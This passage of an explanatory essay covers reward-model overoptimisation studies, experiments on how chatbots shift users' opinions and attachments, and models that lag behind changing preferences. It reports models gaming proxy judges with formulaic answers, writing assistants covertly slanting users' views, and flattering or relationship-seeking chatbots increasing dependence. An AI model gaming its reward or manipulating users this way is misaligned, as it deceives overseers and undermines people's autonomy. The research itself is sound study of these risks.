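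It is expensive to keep asking people for their opinion, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model, whose verdicts they treated as the truth. They trained a proxy on labels from the gold model, optimised a language model against the proxy, and tracked both scores. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y and π(y) is its probability after training, then

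KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If a model gave a certain type of answer 1% of the time and training makes it give only that type, without changing its choice among them, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the results, the gold score at first rises like the square root of the divergence and then declines. Early on, therefore, a model has to move four times as far to double its gain, and eventually moving further makes it worse.

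Developers often penalize a model for diverging from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, at a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score the model could reach but did not measurably improve its gold score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a language model as the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, they trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of written criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 questions.

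The two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, a fairly small decline. On science questions it fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in one judge could not make the two curves diverge, but errors that changed as the answers changed might. They also found that the answers became more alike and more formulaic late in training, which suggests that the model had found easy ways to satisfy the criteria. Dropping a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

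This gives some support to Yudkowsky's prediction that a system would appear to work early in its development. Anyone who stopped testing at step 200 would have concluded that the reward was sound. But the failure was much milder than the one he predicted, since the model only wrote worse answers.

A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of answers, so choosing the best-scoring answer does no damage. Quality declines when the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds, and in practice they often seem to. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rising proxy scores with falling quality as a remarkably consistent pattern across training methods and model sizes.

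The closest test of Hibbard's turn to relearning is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). In each of four training rounds, the researchers collected fresh preferences about the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised against it again. With the first round's reward model, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, at least when each round of optimisation started from the original language model. Keeping the preference data from every round worked best.

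So relearning helped a good deal, as Hibbard expected, but it did not solve the problem. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, the model often failed to recover from earlier damage. This is a little like Yudkowsky's worry about late correction, though researchers can restart a language model, whereas nobody could undo a superintelligence's changes to the world.

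The experiment also leaves out the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012. Wolf and colleagues used a fixed network with seven billion parameters as their raters. The language model's output could not change this network's preferences, so each new round of labels was fresh evidence about the same preferences. Alice's labels in the second month, however, might partly reflect what her assistant did to her in the first.

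### Do language models weaken the objection?

Language models represent human concepts far better than any system available in 2006. If asked whether a molecule-sized smiley is a happy person, a current model would almost certainly answer no and could explain why. It learned the distinction from an enormous amount of human writing, without needing any labeled smileys.

Language models understand categories like "good" better than Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* would lead one to expect, and this counts against part of the essay. It describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of such categories, which no training data can fully specify. His defenders often say that the point was always about motivation, and that a superintelligence would understand what people meant but not act on it. That is a good argument, but the essay also treats the understanding itself as hard to convey.

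One of his comparisons is also less convincing now. He mocked the idea of making a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by learning from games against itself, although it also searched ahead when choosing its moves. But AlphaZero always had correct labels because the rules of chess settle who won, however strange the position, and nobody has such rules for happiness.

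The objection holds up better when the language model's grasp of a concept is used as a target. GPT-4o-mini presumably had a reasonable idea of what a good medical answer looks like, and Yang and colleagues gave it written criteria as well. Yet late in training, the criteria that it passed and the stronger judge rejected still made up about 40% of all criteria. A judge can be right about nearly all ordinary answers and still make a poor goal, because optimisation searches for the answers that the judge overrates.

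Better judges probably allow more optimisation before the answers get worse. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards, and the stronger judge did detect the decline. But Yang and colleagues never trained against the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, so its scores don't show how well it would have worked as the training target.

A richer concept of happiness might also help with Hibbard's later error. As he told Powell, a detector with the ordinary human concept of life satisfaction would not count people as happy because their pleasure centres were stuck on. It would have more trouble with changes that people often cause in one another, such as coming to expect less. Alice was sincerely satisfied after her assistant soothed her worries about her health, so a better concept of satisfaction would not have stopped the assistant.

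## How much does AI change what people want?

Alice's assistant changes her, but how much real systems change people is an empirical question. Quite a few experiments now bear on it, although most measured something other than preferences. A chatbot can affect what someone believes, feels, does or wants, and any of these can change without the others.

### How much people change without AI

Any effect of AI has to be compared with how much people's preferences change anyway, which depends on the kind of preference. Kanwal and Tran review research on four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments to being a certain sort of person, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Short-term wants can change within hours. For example, hunger makes people less patient, and people who plan to wait for a larger reward often take a smaller one once it is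 available immediately.

Abstract values are much more stable. Large cross-national surveys find that they differ between generations, and that the differences are closely linked to how secure people's economies and institutions are. Over a single life, teenagers are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people care more about close relationships. Studies that follow the same adults over time find that their personalities tend to shift towards greater self-control. These changes usually take years, so a noticeable shift in Alice's values within a month would be surprising, though a similar shift in her taste in dinners would not.

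People also change their preferences by acting on them. A classic finding from social psychology is that after choosing between two things, people value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Part of this could be an illusion. If Alice carelessly gives two mugs the same rating and then picks the blue one, she probably liked it slightly more all along, and a more careful second rating would show a gap even if her tastes hadn't changed. Kanwal and Tran cite later work, including brain imaging, that supports a real effect, mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. If that is right, an assistant could change what people want just by making some choices easier than others, without persuading them of anything.

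### A few minutes with a chatbot

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, running on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions slanted the suggestions towards the view that social media is good for society for some participants, and towards the view that it is bad for others. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the side its suggestions supported.

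They then answered a survey without the assistant's help. Of those whose assistant had praised social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favorable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by the standards of psychology, but the whole task took only about six minutes.

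Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But those who spent four to six minutes writing also shifted towards its view. The suggestions affected people's writing from the first sentence, which counts against the idea that good arguments gradually convinced them. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, much as people seem to infer their preferences from their choices.

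Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Writers in a later study by Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), *Reactive Writers*, also missed the influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the final text. Knowing about the bias may not help much. A 2026 follow-up tested more than 2,500 people on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The follow-up's lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in their attitudes.

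The 2023 experiment measured attitudes to social media, which combine beliefs about its effects with a judgement of whether those effects are good. It measured them only once, shortly after the writing task, so the shift could have disappeared within a day.

Evidence on persuasion in open debate has a similar limitation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate propositions, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

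When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with an ordinary human opponent (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The widely quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time comes from converting odds of 1.812 to 1 into a probability (1.812/2.812). That figure leaves out ties, which are probably common on a five-point scale. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on that scale.

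The 2025 paper also reported that personalised GPT-4 beat GPT-4 without the information. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). GPT-4 without the information had no clear advantage over a human opponent either. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 with the information beat ordinary human debaters, but not how much of the advantage came from the information.

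In every other condition, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. That side was assigned at random, so their earlier opinions can't easily explain the shift. Perhaps arguing for something made them believe it, as writing may have done in the co-writing experiment.

Support for a policy resembles a preference more than a factual belief does, because someone who comes to favour school uniforms wants schools to be different. But a participant might have learned something about uniforms while wanting the same things for children as before. A single rating of agreement cannot show whether the participant's goals changed or only their beliefs about uniforms.

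The best evidence that a short conversation can have lasting effects concerns beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation averaging 8.4 minutes in total, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. People from the first study rated their belief again after ten days and after two months, and the effect had not measurably faded.

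These figures come from the original analysis. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern because the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The main results stand. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

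This effect was much larger and lasted longer than the one in the co-writing experiment, but we can probably learn little from it about preference drift. The AI gave people evidence about a factual question, and many of them revised their answer. A person who stops believing that an election was stolen may well stop wanting to protest about it, yet still care just as much about fair elections.

### Weeks and months

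Longer experiments come closer to measuring what people want. The most informative is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created different versions of the chatbot by adding an adjustable pattern to the internal activity of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B. Turning the pattern up made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and try to befriend the user, while turning it down made the chatbot cold and formal.

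Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, and Kirk and colleagues measured both, along with mood, beliefs and wellbeing. The table shows the difference, in points on scales from 0 to 100, between people with relationship-seeking chatbots and people with relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Kind of change | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | Liking | +11 points in the first session, +4 by the twentieth |
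| How positive people felt after a conversation | Mood | +2.5 points on average, shrinking over the month |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Wanting | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Wanting | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is conscious and has feelings | Belief | +4.9 points |
| Choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end | Behaviour | No significant difference |
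| Emotional health after four weeks | Wellbeing | None (0.00 standard deviations) |

The intention to seek AI companionship is the closest thing here to a preference, and changing it seems to take repeated exposure. In a parallel study, 1,506 people each had a single conversation with a chatbot, and the type of chatbot made no significant difference to this intention a month later.

People may simply have discovered that they enjoy AI companionship, in which case their underlying preferences would not have changed. This is hard to rule out, because participants still found the friendlier chatbots somewhat more engaging at the end of the month. But it doesn't explain the about 23% of participants who wanted the chatbot more as the month went on while liking it less. The friendlier chatbots produced roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them.

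Moderately friendly chatbots had the strongest effects, since people found the friendliest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the most effective level of friendliness. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations. Judging by the fall from 11 points to 4, such ratings exaggerate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot after a month.

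Another way to measure a preference is to offer people a choice. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. But they chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study of 12 sessions in which talking to an AI that flattered and agreed with people made contact with other humans seem less appealing. This is a change in what people like, though it could easily become a change in what they want.

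Longer studies tend to have weaker designs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and they chose for themselves whether to use the service, so lonely people may simply have kept using it. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but this correction depends on assumptions about who left.

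Recommender systems have influenced far more people for far longer, but field experiments on them don't always measure whether preferences change. The Twitter experiment by Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured which tweets people wanted at the time, but not whether years of ranked tweets had already changed their tastes. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign users to different rankings for months and then offer them all the same choices.

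### Why the induced shift is hard to isolate

In principle, a randomised experiment can substitute for the inaction baseline, because researchers can use the control group to observe how similar people change without AI. If the average preference rises by 8 points in the group given AI and by 2 points in the control group, the best estimate of the shift caused by AI is 6 points.

This only works if the control group goes without AI, which has become difficult to arrange. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) mentions an earlier experiment whose control group was told to use AI and the internet as usual. If AI shifts people's preferences in proportion to how much they use it, and the control group uses it half as much as the treated group, a true shift of 6 points would look like 3. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship,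 social contact or emotional support in the previous year, and everyone in the four-week trial talked to some version of the chatbot. The 5.8 points in the table are a difference between two kinds of AI, so they don't show how either group would have changed without any AI.

AI can also influence people who avoid it, through people who use it. If Alice's friend has no assistant but eats with her every week, he may pick up some of her new habits. Comparing the two would then underestimate the assistant's effect on Alice.

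Researchers can instead take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that experiments that introduce people to AI can only show its effects on new users. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 popular assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact with people, but its general mood did not change significantly.

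The trial also gives weak evidence about preferences, since participants could go back to AI afterwards. Two weeks later, the people who had abstained for longer reported spending considerably less time with AI than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not statistically significant. The longer abstainers may have changed how they thought about their AI use more than how much they used it, or the smaller sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

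A person who gives up AI is still different from one who never had it. If Alice loses her assistant for two weeks, she has still had months of it soothing her worries. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, so the history of use seems to matter. This kind of experiment would not detect a change that persists after AI is removed, because both groups would still have the change.

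Measuring a preference can also alter it. Kanwal and Tran note that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Someone who has just stated an opinion may also feel committed to it. For this reason, Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought about social media before it. The assistant had influenced even these answers, by 14% of a standard deviation. So if a researcher asks Alice what she wanted before she got her assistant, her answer may reflect its influence.

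Repeated measurement has its own problems. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Part of the increase may have come from the end of the study, although it was steeper with the friendlier chatbots. Early questions may also affect later answers. A partial remedy is to question only a random half of the participants at the start. If the two halves differ at the end, the first round of questions probably had an effect.

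### Detecting a system's own influence

Outside an experiment, a company sees only a stream of data about its users, which changes for many reasons. Standard software can detect that the data have changed, but not whether the company's own system caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CheckerBoard, which deliberately varies a model's predictions to detect changes that those predictions cause.

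Suppose a lender wants to know whether approving some people leads more people like them to apply. It can test this by splitting applicants into two income groups. For the first 1,000 applications, the lender approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, regardless of what its usual model would have predicted. It then swaps the groups after every 1,000 applications. If approval attracts similar applicants, each group should grow while the lender is approving it and shrink while the lender is rejecting it. A recession would also change who applies, but its effect would be unlikely to reverse every time the lender swapped the groups.

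The method measures this by comparing the first 100 and last 100 cases in each block. For each type of case, such as people who would repay a loan, it calculates how much more or less common that type became when the imposed prediction was right and when it was wrong. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It detected strong feedback reliably and usually ignored changes from other causes, unless those changes came faster than the swaps. With the test's threshold set at 1%, it still raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs where the predictions had no influence, so a single alarm is weak evidence. The method also did well on real data about loans and water quality with artificial feedback added. It failed completely on credit card data in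 which one of the two categories made up only 0.172% of transactions. Nobody had tried it on a system whose predictions were really influencing people.

Their experiments also show why ordinary monitoring can miss this kind of influence. One standard detector, which checks for a rise in the model's errors, never detected the feedback because the feedback could make the model more accurate. Once a model has pushed the data into a stable state, the data stop changing, so no detector can find any drift. A company that begins testing after its users have stopped changing may wrongly conclude that it never influenced them.

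CheckerBoard would be hard to use on Alice. It requires deliberately wrong predictions, which Gower-Winter and colleagues admit may be infeasible or unethical. Her assistant would have to soothe her worries in some weeks and press her to eat well in others, regardless of what it thought best. The comparison also assumes that her preferences respond to each switch fairly quickly. If soothing affects her for as long as the conspiracy dialogues affected people's beliefs, the effect would carry over into the weeks of pressing, and the difference between the two kinds of week would largely disappear.

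## What happens when the model falls behind the person?

An assistant can fail Alice without influencing her at all. If her tastes change faster than its model of her, it will keep acting on her old preferences. Giving new evidence more weight can help the model keep up, but the assistant may then mistake a temporary change, such as a week when Alice has a cold, for a lasting one.

### Lag and noise

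Suppose Alice's liking for spicy food is a single number that rises by 0.002 a day. Every dinner gives the assistant a reading of it, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The assistant moves its estimate m a fraction r of the way to each new reading x:

m(t+1) = m(t) + r(x(t) − m(t))

Older readings fade gradually. With r = 0.11, a reading loses half its weight in about six days.

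The estimate goes wrong in two ways. It lags behind Alice, and the lag stops growing once each day's correction equals each day's drift. That happens when r × lag = 0.002, so the lag is 0.002/r. The estimate also picks up noise. Each update keeps a fraction (1 − r)² of the existing noise variance and adds r² × 0.01, and these balance when the variance is 0.01r/(2 − r). The expected squared error is therefore

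(0.002/r)² + 0.01r/(2 − r)

The table gives its square root as the typical total error.

| r | Lag | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The error is smallest near r = 0.11. Updating much too slowly is worse than updating much too fast. At r = 0.01, the assistant's error is twice what it would be if it relied only on the last dinner.

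The best r depends on how fast Alice is changing, which the assistant doesn't know. If she drifted ten times faster, the best r would be about 0.46. If she never changed, the assistant should weight old and new readings equally.

Even the best r leaves a typical error of 0.03 that more dinners cannot remove, because Alice's preferences keep changing while the evidence accumulates. Something similar holds in the general theory of learning from drifting rewards, which *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) reviews. Theorists measure dynamic regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who always knew the current rewards. Under certain conditions, one established algorithm keeps dynamic regret to the order of T^(2/3)P^(1/3) + T^(3/4) over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where P is the total distance that the rewards move. If the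 rewards drift steadily, P and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average shortfall per step will shrink. According to the same paper, a method from Wei and Luo (2021) comes close to the best possible regret without requiring the amount of drift to be known in advance.

### Discarding old data

The assistant could instead average only the most recent readings, which is called a sliding window. In Alice's case, a window of 17 dinners gives almost exactly the same lag and noise as letting old readings fade with r = 0.11.

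A third method is to discard all the data at regular intervals and start again. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) compares restarts and sliding windows on a simulated pendulum whose controller loses half its maximum force partway through training. A learner that kept all its old data continued to accumulate errors at a constant rate, while the versions with restarts or windows adapted. Keeping data for longer gave these versions more to learn from but also more bias.

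These methods forget old data at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A change-point detector keeps all the data until it detects a sudden jump, then discards what came before. This seems well suited to life events, such as Alice's new job, but small jumps take much longer to detect than large ones. If her liking for spicy food jumped by 0.5, the reading from a single dinner would be five standard deviations from what the assistant expected. If it jumped by only 0.05, the assistant would need about 36 dinners before the jump equaled three standard errors, because the average of n readings has a standard error of 0.1/√n.

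Different preferences also need different amounts of evidence. When Jiang and colleagues built the user profiles for their test, they gave a candidate preference one point for each explicit action that supported it and half a point for each implicit one. A long-term preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, but a short-term interest needed only 3. They chose these thresholds by trial and error. The distinction between long-term and short-term preferences makes sense for an assistant too, because Alice may be interested in Portuguese restaurants only while she is on holiday in Lisbon.

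### Training language models on changing preferences

The same idea works for language models. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model straight from people's comparisons of answers, without fitting a separate reward model first. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is their reward function. If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose it about 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO treats R as constant, so a comparison from two years ago counts as much as one from yesterday.

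*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) introduces non-stationary DPO, which lets R change over time and multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by γ raised to the power of its age. With γ = 0.95, a comparison that is 50 steps old counts for about 8% as much as a new one. This is the same weighting as the fading memory from Alice's dinners when r = 0.05.

Tests of non-stationary DPO used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model, and several kinds of simulated drift. In one test, the training labels moved gradually over 100 steps from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO then predicted the final preferences on new questions more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO.

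In another test, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The advantage of discounting older data reached about 20 percentage points when the two models disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late, leaving few up-to-date examples. Without drift, discounting did no harm.

These results are encouraging, but the problem was easier in the experiments than it would be in practice. In some of them, Son and colleagues calculated γ using the time of the switch, which a real developer would have to guess. Their mathematical guarantee also requires a known limit on the total drift, and it is weaker than the usual guarantee for unchanging preferences. Its bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

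The finished model is also fixed, so although it starts out closer to people's current preferences than ordinary DPO would leave it, it still falls behind as those preferences change. The obvious remedy is to retrain it periodically. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, describes methods that fit the latest preferences while penalising departures from behaviour learned in earlier training. The penalty matters because people's preferences don't all change together. A company that gives less weight to last year's ratings because people now want shorter answers might also weaken what those ratings taught its chatbot about dangerous requests.

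### How much real feedback drifts

The best large-scale evidence suggests that some kinds of feedback drift much more than others. Chen (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and either pick the better one or say that both are bad. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024.

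People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Training on comparisons should be fairly safe from this kind of drift, but with ratings out of ten, a system's answers might appear to be getting worse. The site is open to anyone, so part of the rise in standards may come from new voters who expect more.

In the kidney-allocation experiments, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later answers. They looked closely at the 153 people whose answers to repeated questions and apparent decision rules were least consistent. For this group, the models' error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Inconsistency alone would make someone hard to predict, but it wouldn't make the predictions steadily worse. Some had probably changed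 their minds, though growing tiredness could produce a similar pattern.

Keswani and colleagues point out that giving recent choices more weight suits a person who has really changed their mind, but a person who is merely wavering calls for a method that is robust to noise. If Alice is wavering and her assistant follows her latest choices, its behavior will keep changing too.

### Changes that nobody states

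Weighting recent data more heavily works only if those data reveal the new preference. In HorizonBench, simulated users mention life events without saying how their preferences have changed. One user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. Li and colleagues gave 25 language models six months of such conversations and asked which of five replies the user would now prefer. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually matched the old preference.

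The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers were the outdated reply, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. Both effects are fairly small. The models struggled to work out what users wanted even when their preferences hadn't changed, partly because Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

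In a follow-up with newer models, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations that mattered for each question. Their accuracy was 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full six-month history, so they weren't simply overlooking evidence in it. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. People were much better at inferring the change. When annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions.

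Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8% when a sliding window limited it to the ten most recent turns of conversation. Ten turns is a very short window, but a longer one would have the same weakness if the crucial event happened three months ago. An assistant would probably do better to trust its older readings of Alice's preferences less after learning of a life event, and to ask her whether she still wants what she used to want.

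### When the person is still learning

Alice's behaviour can also change while her preferences stay the same, because she is still learning how things work. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) notes that most methods for inferring objectives from decisions assume the objectives are static. Many also assume that the person's behaviour is static, which is a separate mistake.

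Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured the damage with simulated people who moved around a small grid containing a hole and two reward squares. Each person valued each reward square at a whole number from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions. Before seeing any moves, an observer would give the true function a probability of 4%.

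Some of the simulated people were experts from the start, while others began with no knowledge and improved with practice. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, it assigned the true reward function a probability of just over 4%, even after watching 181 attempts. The earliest attempts were the most misleading. Mistaking an expert for a learner also led to poor inferences.

An observer can avoid this by simulating the learning. For each possible reward function, it works out what a person with that function would have learned from their experience so far and what they would do next. It then raises the probability of the functions whose predictions matched the person's actual moves. The observer's model of the learning process needn't be exactly right. In one set of tests, the observer used the wrong value for a setting that controls how people learn from later rewards, and over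 most of the range it still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

Learners can even reveal more about their preferences than experts do. If two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Someone still learning how the buttons work who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

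Giles and Chan used simulated people whose reward functions never changed, so their method handles people discovering what they already value, but not changes in their values. It also needs a reasonable model of how people learn, which was easy to supply in simulation. Their results do support the simple precaution of letting people practise before collecting data from them.

### An assistant that holds its user back

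So far, the assistant has only watched Alice. If it also influences her, a slow model can slow her down as well. The full model by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in July 2026, describes how. It adds something for the user to adapt to, E, which stands for the values that would serve them best in their present circumstances. For a single user and without random exploration, the model reduces to two equations:

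dV/dt = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = r(V − M)

V is the user's values and M is the assistant's record of them, as in the earlier example of Alice and her assistant meeting partway. The record's updating rate is r (λ in that example), the assistant's pull is a (α in that example), and the rate at which the user learns from experience is w.

Suppose circumstances change steadily, so that E moves at speed v. After a while, V and M also move at speed v, each a constant distance behind. The second equation then gives v = r(V − M), so the record trails the user by v/r. Putting this into the first equation gives the user's own lag:

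E − V = (a + r)v / (rw)

With the simulations' default values (a = r = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), Alice lags by 0.08. Without an assistant, she would lag by v/w, or 0.04. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, with r = 0.01, her lag grows to 0.44. That is eleven times her lag without an assistant, although nobody intended to hold her back.

The gap between the record and the user, v/r, doesn't depend on the assistant's pull, a. If a rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's lag triples to 0.24, but the record still trails the user by only 0.02.

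Users might not notice that they are falling behind. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people are less likely to use an assistant that matches them badly, and by default set the probability of use to e^(−5(V − M)²). Even at r = 0.01, this probability is 82%. They call this a trust trap, because the assistant matches the person closely enough that they keep using it while both fall behind. Flattery makes this worse by hiding the mismatch.

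In one extension of the model, assistants also filter what people learn about the world. If half of what Alice hears about her circumstances is filtered through the assistant's record, her lag at the default settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In another extension, society's norms follow the population's average values. If norms follow people as fast as people learn from experience, norms move at half the speed of outside events when assistants exert no pull, a third with the default pull, and a twelfth with r = 0.01.

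### Recovery after a shock

Circumstances can also change overnight, for instance if Alice loses her job. In simulations of 1,000 users with assistants, Tomašev and colleagues suddenly moved the best values by 0.8 and counted the steps until the users' average benefit regained 90% of its former level. Recovery took longer when the assistants pulled harder, and it slowed sharply when a was above 0.25 and r was below 0.1.

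The two equations give a rough estimate of how long the user takes to adjust. If V, M and E start at the same value and E then jumps, with w = 0.05 throughout, the user needs the following number of steps to cover 90% of the distance.

| Assistant | Steps to cover 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| a = 0.1, r = 0.1 | 98 |
| a = 0.5, r = 0.1 | 287 |
| a = 0.1, r = 0.01 | 608 |

Tomašev and colleagues also ran a shorter simulation with a larger shock, and they describe the population with a = 0.5 as trapped. "Trapped" overstates it, because they also prove that every disturbance eventually dies away when all the rates are positive. The run ended 120 steps after the shock. By the two equations, users with the default r and w would have covered about 63% of the distance by then and would still have been moving. This kind of lock-in is a long delay, which may be bad enough if it lasts years.

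The lag becomes permanent when the model is fixed (r = 0). The user then settles w/(a + w) of the way to the new best values, or a third of the way with a = 0.1. If circumstances keep drifting, the user keeps falling further behind.

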